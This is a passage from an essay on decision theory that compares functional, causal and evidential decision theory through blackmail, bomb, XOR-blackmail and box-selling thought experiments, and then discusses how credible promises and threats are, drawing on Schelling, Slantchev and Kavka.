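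The 2022 commenter objects that this solution abandons the distinction between goals and strategies, because a decision theory should say how to get what you want, and Schwarz has changed what the agent wants. The commenter is right, but this counts against Schwarz only if decision theory alone is supposed to protect people from blackmail.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

Blackmail cases may make FDT look better than it is, because many people like the idea of standing up to a blackmailer. The Bomb case in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has no blackmailer. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you. She put the bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that you would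 take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take the right-hand box. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking the left-hand box with the bomb in it. If your procedure outputs "left" on seeing a bomb, the predictor almost certainly foresaw that and put no bomb in the box, which saves you $100. The false alarm rule gives the same result. With a demand of $100 and a false alarm rate of one in a trillion trillion, a follower of FDT pays only if burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. This result depends heavily on the predictor's accuracy. If she erred once in a million cases, anyone who valued their life at more than $100 million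 would also pay under FDT.

MacAskill argues that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that someone who is certain what state the world is in, and what each option would yield, should take the option that yields the most. Refusing to pay in mechanical blackmail also violates it, if the target is certain that the program will do what the letter says. Someone who already accepts refusing there will probably reject the principle, so it can't settle the matter alone, though Bomb vividly shows how bad the outcome of rejecting it can be.

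Abram Demski, who defends FDT in the comments on MacAskill's critique, compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who has just lost a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favor and complains that the bet no longer looks rational. He thinks a decision problem should come with a clear account of how people get into it, and that a policy should be judged by how well it does on average given that account. By that test, taking the left-hand box is easily the better policy. People take far greater risks to save $100, and someone who heard about the boxes before the predictor ran her simulation would probably want to commit to taking the left-hand one.

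In reply to this test, MacAskill imagines someone who thought she preferred avocado sandwiches but, after tasting both kinds, found that she prefers hummus. Avocado is the better choice by her earlier beliefs, but she should obviously eat the hummus. Demski answers that he uses her earlier beliefs to judge policies rather than single choices. By those beliefs, the best policy is to eat whichever she turns out to like, which means eating hummus. The best policy usually uses new information in the ordinary way, as it does here. Bomb is an exception because someone has acted on a forecast of how the agent would use the information.

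Another commenter points out that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If the simulation showed an empty left-hand box, then taking that box is the correct response to seeing it empty, and someone who sees a bomb can take the right-hand box without violating FDT. If the simulation showed a bomb, a person who sees one can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. A selfish person might still reason that if she is the simulation, her choice won't matter to her because she is about to vanish anyway, and if she is real, taking the left-hand box will kill her, so she should take the right-hand one. The commenter thinks updateless theories can't reproduce this reasoning, because they rank whole histories of the world and can't favor one copy of a person just for being "me".

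Some later writers have changed the story to make FDT's answer seem more natural, or less. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) turns the predictor into a ransomware gang that can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. A refusal would waste the gang's time and draw unwanted attention, so the gang attacks only companies it predicts will pay. A company with a policy of refusing is almost always safe, but very occasionally loses its data. This makes taking the bomb look like an unlucky outcome of a sensible policy. But people who admire companies that refuse ransoms may be thinking of future attacks, and the person in MacAskill's case is the last in the universe and will never face the choice again.

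The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), argues the other way with a case much like the revival example. A predictor puts everyone into a deep sleep and wakes only those who it predicts will cut off one of their own legs thirty years later. It is right 99.9 percent of the time, and the amputation does nobody any good. FDT recommends that anyone who values waking up highly enough cut off the leg. In the revival example, the target might feel that it owes the proposer $1,000, but this case involves only a forecast and no such debt. Most people would surely keep the leg.

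### Whether the forecast is the right kind

FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer's forecast depends on the target's decision procedure, and MacAskill argues that most forecasts don't. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. A follower of FDT would pay a blackmailer who picked her victims by nationality. MacAskill adds that there is no sharp line between such a correlation and a genuine model of the target's decision procedure. A tiny change in the blackmailer's method could therefore switch FDT's recommendation from paying to refusing, which he finds implausible.

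MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. Suppose a foreign calculator works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run different procedures if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same procedure if it means the opposite there. He thinks nothing about the machines themselves settles which is true, and the same would apply to a blackmailer's target and the blackmailer's model of it.

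Some defenders treat the connection as part of the problem's description. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) assumes that the chooser and the predictor both depend on the chooser's procedure, and argues that taking one box in Newcomb's problem must then be right. But a real blackmail target would first have to establish that this assumption is true.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* offers a way to do that. A target starts with CDT's recommendation, then looks for a process elsewhere whose inputs and outputs match its own once relabeled, as the two calculators' do. It can use ordinary evidence such as shared code, tests, and the predictor's record. It then weights the benefit of acting on the match by the probability that the match is real. If it finds no useful match, it follows CDT. The sudden switch that bothers MacAskill then happens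 at the point where a useful match appears. Demski replies similarly that CDT's advice can also flip after a tiny change in what causes what.

This version would often recommend paying an ordinary blackmailer. The post considers a shrewd human who predicts people by gut feeling, and concludes that a chooser should usually take both boxes because the predictor's instincts are too limited. At the opposite extreme, it considers a chooser who can tell whether it is inside the predictor's simulation. That chooser should take one box in the simulation and two in reality. A target with the same ability could refuse in the blackmailer's simulation and pay if a letter ever came. At a false alarm rate of 0.09 percent, this would cost the target 90 cents on average.

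### A theory of commitment

The two sides may be answering different questions. MacAskill writes that FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". He distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for making decisions. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate does worse than one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be recommending a procedure when they argue that followers of FDT end up with more.

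His alternative, which he calls Global CDT, judges acts, characters and rules by their effects. On this view, a person who has received the letter should pay, but the right kind of person to be is one who wouldn't. These verdicts are consistent because an act and a character have different effects. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same distinction about a $100 demand from a reliable predictor. It is better to be disposed to refuse, but that doesn't make it rational to refuse once the threat has come.

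On this view, FDT makes more sense as a theory of what to bind yourself to do before anyone threatens you than as a theory of choice. CDT, EDT and FDT all favor binding yourself to refuse to pay a blackmailer who predicts well enough, provided you do it before the forecast. You could even resolve today to act, in every case from now on, as you would have wanted to bind yourself to act. If you kept that resolution, you would behave much as a follower of FDT does, without having to believe that your choice influences past forecasts. Whether you would keep it under a real threat of ruin, let alone a bomb, is a question for psychology. To be deterred, the blackmailer would also have to know that you would keep it.

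The theories still differ on what someone should do if she never made the resolution and has already received the letter. Under CDT and EDT, she should pay. Under FDT, she should refuse, as though she had committed herself. Demski defends refusing by arguing that the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should choose the best acts. Critics deny that a good policy always picks out rational acts. Derek Parfit's threat-ignorer, for instance, acts irrationally because of a disposition that it was rational to acquire. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* summarizes the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and doubts that the word "rational" settles who is correct. That seems only partly right to me, because she still has to pay or refuse, but neither side gives her a reason that the other would have to accept.

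A general commitment also differs slightly from FDT, because its effect depends on when the target makes it. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a variant they call retro blackmail. The researcher copies the AI system's original code before the system gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it can't give in. The researcher knows about this chance and uses the copy to predict whether the system will take it. A follower of CDT doesn't rewrite itself, because it reasons that doing so can't affect the copy or the prediction, and that if the threat is coming anyway, it had better stay able to pay. If it were certain that the copy would also decline to rewrite itself, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid the change, because being unable to give in would raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. A follower of FDT rewrites itself because it expects the copy to reach the same conclusion,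 so the researcher leaves it alone.

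## Schemes that extract money from evidential or causal reasoners

Followers of CDT and EDT both pay in mechanical blackmail. A predictor can also take money from followers of just one of these theories, without threatening anyone. Critics of EDT describe a letter that gets followers of EDT to pay but that followers of CDT ignore. Critics of CDT describe a pair of boxes that followers of CDT will buy at a loss, while followers of EDT won't buy them.

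### The letter about a scandal

Soares and Fallenstein call their version evidential blackmail. As in counterfactual blackmail, an AI system has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher with its source code can predict it perfectly. This time there are rumors about the chief executive of a company the system has invested in. The system thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would force the executive to resign and cost the system $150 million. The researcher, who has a reputation for honesty, finds out whether there is a scandal and drafts a letter asking for $100 million. The researcher sends it only if exactly one of these statements is true:

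- There is no scandal, and the system will pay on reading the letter.
- There is a scandal, and the system will not pay on reading the letter.

The letter explains this rule but doesn't say which statement is true. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the same story about a homeowner who may have termites. The infestation would do $1,000,000 of damage, and the letter asks for $1,000. They call the scheme XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is.

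If the AI system follows EDT, it pays when it reads the letter. Given that the letter came, paying would mean that there is no scandal and the system loses $100 million, while refusing would mean that there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. If the system follows CDT, it refuses, because paying can't change whether the scandal has happened and would only add $100 million to its losses.

A follower of FDT also refuses. Changing its output from "refuse" to "pay" would change the researcher's prediction, and so the cases in which the letter arrives, but the chance of a scandal would stay at 0.4 percent.

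| Output on reading the letter | If there is a scandal (0.4%) | If there is no scandal (99.6%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $150 million | Letter, pays $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $150 million | No letter, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

The average cost of paying is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, and the average cost of refusing is 0.004 × $150 million. Payers and refusers suffer scandals equally often. A policy of paying just means that the letter comes when there is no scandal, which is nearly always.

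Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse to pay, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they would disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has received the termite letter and does have termites. The follower of CDT would say that it would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer, which means a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. The follower of FDT would say that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, though the termites would still have been there.

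Out of 1,000 payers, 996 get the researcher's letter, compared with 4 out of 1,000 refusers. Those 4 refusers were going to lose $150 million each anyway. Paying might still look sensible because payers who get the letter lose $100 million each, while refusers who get it lose $150 million each.

With these figures, a follower of EDT would pay only if the researcher's forecasts were right more than about 99.8 percent of the time for both payers and refusers. If they were right 99 percent of the time, most letters to refusers would be mistakes. A system that got the letter should then think a scandal only about 28 percent likely, even supposing that it refuses. Its expected loss from refusing would be about $43 million, so it would keep its $100 million. The termite letter is more dangerous because it asks for only a thousandth of the possible damage. If the chance of termites were also 0.4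 percent, a follower of EDT would pay $1,000 to a predictor who was right just 60 percent of the time.

### Why self-knowledge doesn't help

EDT's defenders have a standard answer to cases like the smoking lesion, called the tickle defense. *Can you control the past?* explains it by supposing that the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. Someone who notices that she wants to smoke already has evidence that she has the lesion. Smoking would give her no further evidence, so she may as well smoke.

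In Huttegger's account, a tickle is a reliable signal of the underlying state of the world. Let S be the state, A the act and T the tickle. The defense works if

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T),

which means that, for someone who already knows T, the act is no further evidence about S. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated chooser always has such a signal in her own beliefs and desires, the same argument that leads some evidential theorists to take both of Newcomb's boxes. This assumes a lot of self-knowledge. But the letter defeats EDT even if we grant all of it.

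This is because the researcher creates the link between the scandal and the payment by choosing when to send the letter. No hidden cause like the lesion links them, and a scandal doesn't make the system any more or less inclined to pay. Suppose you and a stranger each toss a coin in separate rooms, and a referee rings a bell only if the coins match. Once you hear the bell, your own coin tells you how the stranger's landed, although neither coin affected the other and nothing affected both. Learning more about why your coin landed as it did wouldn't remove this evidence. Similarly, even if the system knew everything about its own beliefs and desires, paying would still go with no scandal, and refusing with a scandal, given the letter.

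Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, proposed another repair, which is to choose only options that are ratifiable. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that you have finally decided on it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, this doesn't help either, because a follower of EDT who knows that she is going to pay for the termite letter will still want to pay. She thinks that if she somehow slipped and refused, the predictor would have foreseen the slip and she would have termites. (If the predictor could foresee only her decision and not the slip, refusing after deciding to pay would save $1,000, so paying would not be ratifiable.)

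A follower of EDT who was already certain that she would refuse couldn't calculate the value of paying, because her formula is undefined for an act with probability zero, so her money would be safe. But Yudkowsky and Soares cite James Joyce's objection that a theory isn't the correct account of rational choice if someone else must first work out the best act and convince the chooser that she will take it.

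### Paying for good news

David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news". This general complaint is less damaging than it sounds, because it is hard for a rational person to manage the news. *Can you control the past?* imagines someone who is 70 percent confident that her candidate lost yesterday's election. She can refuse to read the newspaper or write a happier headline on it, but she should still be 70 percent confident of the loss, and EDT recommends neither action. The letter is different because paying does change what the system should believe about the scandal, and the system pays $100 million for that change.

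Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, argue that Newcomb's problem was the wrong case for Lewis to use, because FDT also recommends taking one box there and doesn't manage the news. They think XOR blackmail supports Lewis better, and they offer a case of their own that needs no exotic predictor.

In their case, kidnappers toss a fair coin. They will release John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. John then goes through two rounds, with his memory erased after the first. In each round a light flashes green for heads or red for tails, with 90 percent reliability. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light to be red in any later round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

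If John doesn't pay, he should be 90 percent confident that he faces torture. If he pays, the two flashes must be red then red, or green then red. In the first sequence, the second flash is uninformative because he rigged it, so the chance of torture is 90 percent. In the second, neither flash is rigged and the two cancel out, so the chance is 50 percent. Paying therefore leaves his confidence in torture between 50 and 90 percent, and a follower of EDT pays $1 to lower it. But the coin has already landed, so paying only makes the red light less informative.

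Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the calculation depends on a disputed question about how to weigh evidence when you don't know what time it is. On one view, John has learned only that he sees red at least once, in which case paying doesn't make torture any less likely. The researcher's letter doesn't raise this difficulty, so it is still useful to critics of EDT despite its unrealistic predictor.

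The most common evidentialist reply is to apply EDT to policies instead of single acts. Before any letter has come, deciding to refuse is no evidence of a scandal. A follower of EDT who could choose a policy then would refuse, because the average loss is $100.2 million from paying and $0.6 million from refusing. It would pay up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refusing. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski accepts that XOR blackmail had seemed the main effective argument for CDT over EDT, but notes that updateless EDT solves it too. He thinks we should want an updateless theory in any case.

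This reply works, but it gives up ordinary EDT. A follower of updateless EDT also leaves the $1,000 when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, which many evidential theorists think is a mistake. Demski also describes a case that updatelessness doesn't seem to fix. A hunter has a list of the robots that like smoking and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. The robots can't tell by introspection whether they like smoking. A robot that follows EDT and does like smoking will mostly abstain, because smoking would suggest that it is on the list. This robot has no earlier point of view from which it could choose a better policy, because it doesn't know its own preferences. Demski concedes that this is a bad way to design a robot.

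Another reply applies if the researcher predicts by running a simulation. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that a target who might be the simulation has to reason more impartially, which makes its conclusions "more updateless". The researcher shows the simulated system the letter whether or not there is a scandal, to find out what it would do. So the real system can't treat seeing the letter as proof that one of the letter's two statements is true. If it gives equal weight to every run in which it could be reading the letter, refusing would leave it only about 0.8 percent confident of a scandal, and it keeps its money. The reply depends on the researcher predicting by simulation, and on the simulated system caring about the real one's money. *Can you control the past?* raises both points against using simulations to defend taking one box under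 CDT.

### Two boxes for a dollar each

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a seller who offers two closed boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer to leave. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, and both of them know this. The buyer has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

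| What the seller predicted | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer takes box 1 | Empty | $3 |
| The buyer takes box 2 | $3 | Empty |
| The buyer takes neither | $3 | $3 |

A follower of CDT can't affect what is in the boxes, so it values each box by how likely it thinks the box is to be full. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be its probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. Box 1 is then full with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. That box holds $3 if full, so it is worth at least $1.50 to the follower of CDT, who expects a profit of at least 50 cents and buys.

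But whichever box it buys, there is a 75 percent chance that the seller predicted the purchase and left that box empty. The buyer therefore loses 25 cents on average (0.25 × $3 − $1). A follower of EDT uses this calculation from the start and buys nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that followers of other theories that recommend one box in Newcomb's problem, including FDT, would also decline. Once a follower of CDT has paid and seen which box it took, it agrees that the box is probably empty and worth only 75 cents on average.

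The seller doesn't have to be very good at predicting people. If she is right 55 percent of the time about which box a buyer will take, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. A follower of CDT still expects to make at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. Any accuracy better than guessing is enough if she sets the prize correctly. Ordinary people are about this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61 percent more often than it lost.

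The usual causal reply to "Why ain'cha rich?" doesn't fit this case well. Lewis said that people who take both of Newcomb's boxes never had a million available to them. Here at least one box always contains $3, and the buyer can always walk away without losing anything. The seller also has a reason to set up the scheme, whereas Newcomb's predictor gives money away. A causal theorist can still point out that someone who refuses to buy, and correctly expects the seller to have foreseen this, passes up two full boxes, either of which would bring a sure profit of $2. But nobody can collect that profit reliably, because the seller leaves a box empty for anyone expected to try.

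### Making the loss certain

A causal theorist might object to the claim that the buyer loses "on average", since the two theories disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier stage. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. She doesn't predict whether the buyer will accept, and the buyer can't commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday.

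On Monday, a follower of CDT treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to forecast. It knows that it will buy a box and that whichever box it buys has only a 25 percent chance of containing $3. It expects to lose 25 cents, so it pays 20 cents to avoid the sale. It therefore loses money for certain, though it could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many regard accepting one as a sign of irrationality.

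The fault seems to lie in what the buyer would do on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that someone who followed EDT on Monday but knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents.

One objection to Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme is that, in a proper Dutch book, the person offering the bets shouldn't know more than the person taking them. To meet it, they suggest having somebody else make the prediction and fill the boxes, then hand them to the seller closed.

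Causal theorists can defend changing their minds about Newcomb's boxes once the predictor has acted, because they can no longer influence what is inside. But the buyer learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday and loses no influence over the boxes, since the prediction was complete by Sunday. The only change is that on Tuesday the buyer is making a choice that was still in the future on Monday.

### Causal replies

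If a follower of CDT chose its box by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't foresee, half of the boxes it bought would be full and it would make 50 cents on average. But CDT gives it no reason to toss the coin. If it is indifferent between the two boxes, the coin looks no better than picking either one, and if it prefers one box, the coin looks worse. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the seller could watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes if she saw one. Tossing a coin would then cause the buyer to get an empty box, so a follower of CDT wouldn't do it and would be as predictable as before. A buyer that is a deterministic computer program can't be unpredictable to a seller who has its code.

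Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help, because no choice here is ratifiable. A buyer who has decided to buy box 1 should expect only box 2 to be full, and a buyer who has decided to buy box 2 should expect only box 1 to be full. A buyer who has decided to buy neither should expect both to be full. Choosing each box with probability one half would be ratifiable if the buyer had a suitable coin, but not if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss.

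Some causal theorists, including Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, think a rational person should keep deliberating until her leanings stop changing. Solomon (2025) sets out the steps in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*. The person works out which option currently looks best, becomes a little more confident that she will choose it, updates her beliefs about the prediction to match, and starts again. If she leans toward box 1, box 2 begins to look better, so she ends up evenly balanced between the boxes. If she leans toward buying neither, both boxes look better, so her confidence that she will decline falls to zero. She therefore still buys a box, although she no longer has a reason to prefer one to the other. Solomon reports that deliberation ends the same way in the Frustrater, a similar problem with a safe envelope containing $40 and two boxes containing $100 between them.

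A buyer who follows CDT also fails to see how valuable a coin would be. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about a man who learns that Death, a perfect predictor, will be waiting for him tomorrow in whichever of two cities he chooses. He values his survival at $1,000,000, and someone offers him a truly random coin for $1 that would give him a 50 percent chance of escape. If he follows CDT, he turns it down, because he treats Death's location as independent of his choice and so acts as if he already had at least a 50 percent chance. Similarly, a buyer who is indifferent between the boxes wouldn't pay a cent for an unpredictable coin, even if the seller did nothing to discourage its use and it would turn an average loss of 25 cents into an average gain of 50 cents.

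Solomon suggests that the wish to play safe may have more to do with risk than with causation. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a risk-averse person gives a good outcome less weight than its probability. If she squares the probability, buying a $1 box that is 50 percent likely to contain $3 is worth −$1 + 0.25 × $3, or −25 cents, so she declines. Causal theorists who think such risk aversion is irrational can instead dismiss the wish to play safe as a mistake.

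But risk aversion doesn't give the buyer a stable reason to decline. Once she is sure she will buy neither box, she should think the seller probably predicted this and filled both. If the seller's mistakes are evenly divided between the boxes, each box is 87.5 percent likely to be full, and a purchase is worth about $1.30 even with the squared weighting. Solomon accepts a similar limit in the Frustrater, where a risk-averse chooser should take a box if she is confident enough that the predictor expected her to take the envelope.

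Solomon also denies that causal theorists need to explain why playing safe is always right. The argument that it is always right relies on how often buyers lose, given what they buy, and causal theorists already reject that kind of reasoning in Newcomb's problem. This position is consistent for the single sale but harder to maintain for the two-stage version, because on Monday the follower of CDT also uses the 25 percent figure and pays 20 cents because of it.

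A more promising reply is that the buyer shouldn't settle on one set of probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a buyer who considers several sets, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judges each option by the set that gives it the lowest expected payoff. This buyer turns down both boxes but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so pays $1,000 more whatever the probabilities are.

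The buyer could instead follow on Tuesday the policy he would have chosen on Monday. Buying nothing is better than paying 20 cents, so he avoids the certain loss. But if there is no Monday offer, he has no earlier choice to follow and still buys a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find it odd that an unrelated earlier decision, such as whether to eat a peppermint, could change what someone should do in Newcomb's problem. They ask what should happen if the Monday offer goes to the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and his decision theory.

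An updateless follower of CDT avoids these difficulties by choosing as if the seller had not yet made her prediction and its policy could still influence what she put in the boxes. It declines to buy, as long as her prediction depends causally on how it makes decisions. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their scheme "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. They seem right about the version that uses a single set of probabilities and judges each act alone, but the scheme doesn't refute every theory that recommends taking both of Newcomb's boxes.

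### What the schemes have to do with threats

The researcher who writes about the scandal sells good news. A follower of EDT buys it because EDT treats any evidence an act provides as a reason to act, even when the researcher produced that evidence by choosing when to write. The seller of boxes sells a bet that she predicted wrongly. A follower of CDT takes the bet because CDT ignores the evidence that the act provides about her prediction, even though the follower will rely on the same evidence a moment later.

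Neither scheme involves a threat. The researcher won't cause a scandal if the system refuses to pay, and the seller won't do anything to a person who doesn't buy. Unlike refusing a real blackmailer, refusing the researcher can't increase the system's losses. So XOR blackmail doesn't show that followers of EDT give in to threats more easily than followers of CDT.

The revival example can be turned into XOR blackmail too. Suppose a stranger learns whether the target is on the proposer's list of people to revive. The stranger sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if the target is on the list and will pay, or is off the list and won't. A follower of EDT would pay, although the stranger has no influence over the list. A follower of FDT would ignore the stranger but pay a proposer who had drawn up the list by predicting who would pay. A follower of FDT therefore has to know who controls the list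 and how they chose the names on it.

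## Whether a rational party would carry out its promise or threat

A target deciding whether to help has to estimate q, the probability that the proposer will do what it announced. One way to do this is to ask what a rational proposer would have reason to do when the time came.

### Working backward from the last move

Suppose the target's help is worth $5,000 to the proposer, and reviving someone costs the proposer $2,000. The target chooses first, and the proposer sees that choice before deciding whether to revive the target.

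| | Proposer's result | Target's result |
|---|---|---|
| Target helps, proposer revives it | $3,000 | $999,000 |
| Target helps, proposer leaves it dead | $5,000 | −$1,000 |
| Target refuses, proposer revives it | −$2,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Target refuses, proposer leaves it dead | $0 | $0 |

Game theorists solve a problem like this by backward induction, working out what the last player would do and then what the player before would do, knowing that. If the target has helped, the proposer ends up with $5,000 by leaving the target dead and $3,000 by reviving it. A proposer that considers only the future effects of its acts will leave the target dead. The target can foresee this, so it keeps its $1,000, and both end up with nothing when the proposer could have had $3,000 and the target $999,000.

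In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) tells a similar story about two farmers, adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops ripen next week and the other's a week later, and each would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and doesn't care what happens to his neighbor. Once his own crops are in, helping with the neighbor's would be work that brings him no benefit. The neighbor knows this, so each harvests alone.

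A costly threat fails in the same way. Suppose the proposer threatens to spend $2,000 on doing the target $50,000 of harm unless it helps. After a refusal, the harm would cost the proposer $2,000 and gain it nothing, so the target can safely refuse. (The blackmailer in mechanical blackmail got around this by writing a program that she couldn't stop.)

In the revival announcement, only the promise to revive those who help is hard to believe. The threat to leave refusers dead is credible because carrying it out saves the proposer $2,000. A proposer that would enjoy having everyone back has the opposite problem, because it would revive those who help but can't convince anyone that it would leave the rest dead.

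Changing the timing shifts the problem to an earlier moment or to the other party. If the proposer acts on a hidden forecast, the temptation comes earlier, when it makes its arrangements. Arranging a revival costs $2,000, and the target can't see the arrangement, so making it won't cause the target to help. If the proposer revives the target first, it has to trust the target to help afterwards, as the driver has to trust Parfit's hitchhiker to pay.

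### What promises and threats cost

A promise costs its maker something when it works, whereas a threat does so when it fails. Slantchev's lecture notes on deterrence, *National Security Strategy* (2014), treat this as the basic difference between them. If a proposer approaches 100 people and 90 of them do as it wants, keeping a promise to revive those 90 costs it $180,000, while carrying out a threat against the other 10 costs it $20,000. If it could predict who would give in and threatened only them, its threats would cost nothing. Equally good predictions wouldn't make promises cheaper, because the proposer would still owe a revival to everyone who helped.

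Threats can also be much larger than promises. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling argues that no threat is too large to work as a deterrent, because its maker never has to carry it out if it succeeds. He allows one exception, for a threat so large that people may find it too awful to believe (Schelling, 1980). By contrast, someone who promises a very large reward has to be able to pay it.

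Promises and threats also differ in who wants them kept. When a promise has worked, the target wants the proposer to keep it and will enforce it if possible. When a threat has failed, neither party wants it carried out, and as Schelling notes, both have an interest in undoing the commitment behind it. So a proposer can bind itself to a promise by giving the target power to enforce it, such as a right to sue, but binding itself to a threat takes a commitment that the target can't release it from.

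### Devices, contracts and reputations

One remedy is to make the response automatic. The proposer could build a machine that revives anyone whose help it registers and that nobody can switch off. Slantchev says such commitments must be irreversible and the other side must be able to observe them. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a device that will contaminate the whole atmosphere if a nuclear bomb goes off on Soviet soil, but doesn't tell the Americans, so the device deters nobody. A machine must also react to the right event, and a warning system sensitive enough to catch every real attack will sometimes mistake a falling satellite for one. Mistakes matter less with a promise, since a machine that occasionally revives someone who refused to help wastes only $2,000.

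A less drastic version is to "burn bridges" by removing the option that would tempt you. Slantchev works through a crisis in which two countries each choose whether to escalate. If both do, each gets −5. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither does, both get 0. In the equilibrium he considers the reasonable prediction, each country escalates 20 percent of the time and expects −0.2 on average. But if one country first makes it impossible for itself to back down, and the other sees this, the other will accept −1 to avoid −5, and the committed country gets 1. Schelling describes such moves as leaving the other side the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster. He suggests that a man may be safer if he visibly carries explosives that any assault would set off than if he controls whether they explode.

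Contracts use the law for the same purpose. Schelling observes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because people would be reluctant to lend money to a company that nobody could sue. He contrasts this with a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would happily promise not to inform on him, but has no way to make the promise binding. One desperate solution is for the prisoner to commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose it. Courts can enforce a promise only if they can tell whether it was kept and someone is there to complain. In the revival example the wronged party is dead, so an heir or trustee would have to sue, perhaps decades later.

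A proposer that deals with many targets may keep its word to protect its reputation. Suppose each honest deal is worth $3,000 to it, and breaking its word once would end all future deals. If d is the chance that each deal is followed by another, its future deals are worth 3,000 × d / (1 − d) dollars. That exceeds the $2,000 cost of a revival when d is above 40 percent. This works only if people hear about broken promises. Slantchev adds that the players must care enough about the future, expect to keep dealing for a long time, and treat conduct in one area as evidence about conduct in others, which he calls "pretty difficult to achieve".

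Reputation also gives the proposer no reason to keep its promise in a deal that everyone knows is the last, so it won't revive the last target. The last target therefore won't help, which leaves the proposer with no reputation to protect in the second-last deal, and so on back to the first. Slantchev shows the same thing happening in a stylized peace process in which one side gives up land and the other gives up violence, both in stages. Each side would get 5 from completing the process, but it stops before the first step, with payoffs of 1 and 0. He thinks real opponents would probably get through a few steps, because neither knows exactly what the other wants. A proposer can give later targets some evidence that it keeps its promises by starting to revive people while it still needs help, rather than planning to revive everybody at the very end.

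The last remedy is for the proposer to care about keeping its word. If it would pay more than $2,000 to avoid breaking a promise, it prefers to revive the target, and backward induction then favors cooperation. Likewise, a sufficiently vengeful proposer would prefer to carry out its threat, much as pride helped Schwarz's Donald to refuse. But it is difficult to show the other side that the preference is real. Schelling suspects that the people who can most easily pretend to have a strong enough desire for revenge are those who actually have one.

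### Intending what you will have no reason to do

All of these remedies change the proposer's options or what it stands to gain. Without any of them, a proposer might still hope to form an intention to revive the target and let the target see that intention. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) is about whether a rational person can form such an intention.

A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and the money will arrive in the morning whether or not you then drink. Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) sets out Kavka's reasoning as follows. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no good reason to drink and a substantial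 reason not to. You know this tonight, and you can't intend to do something you believe you will have no good reason to do. So you can't form the intention, and you don't get the money.

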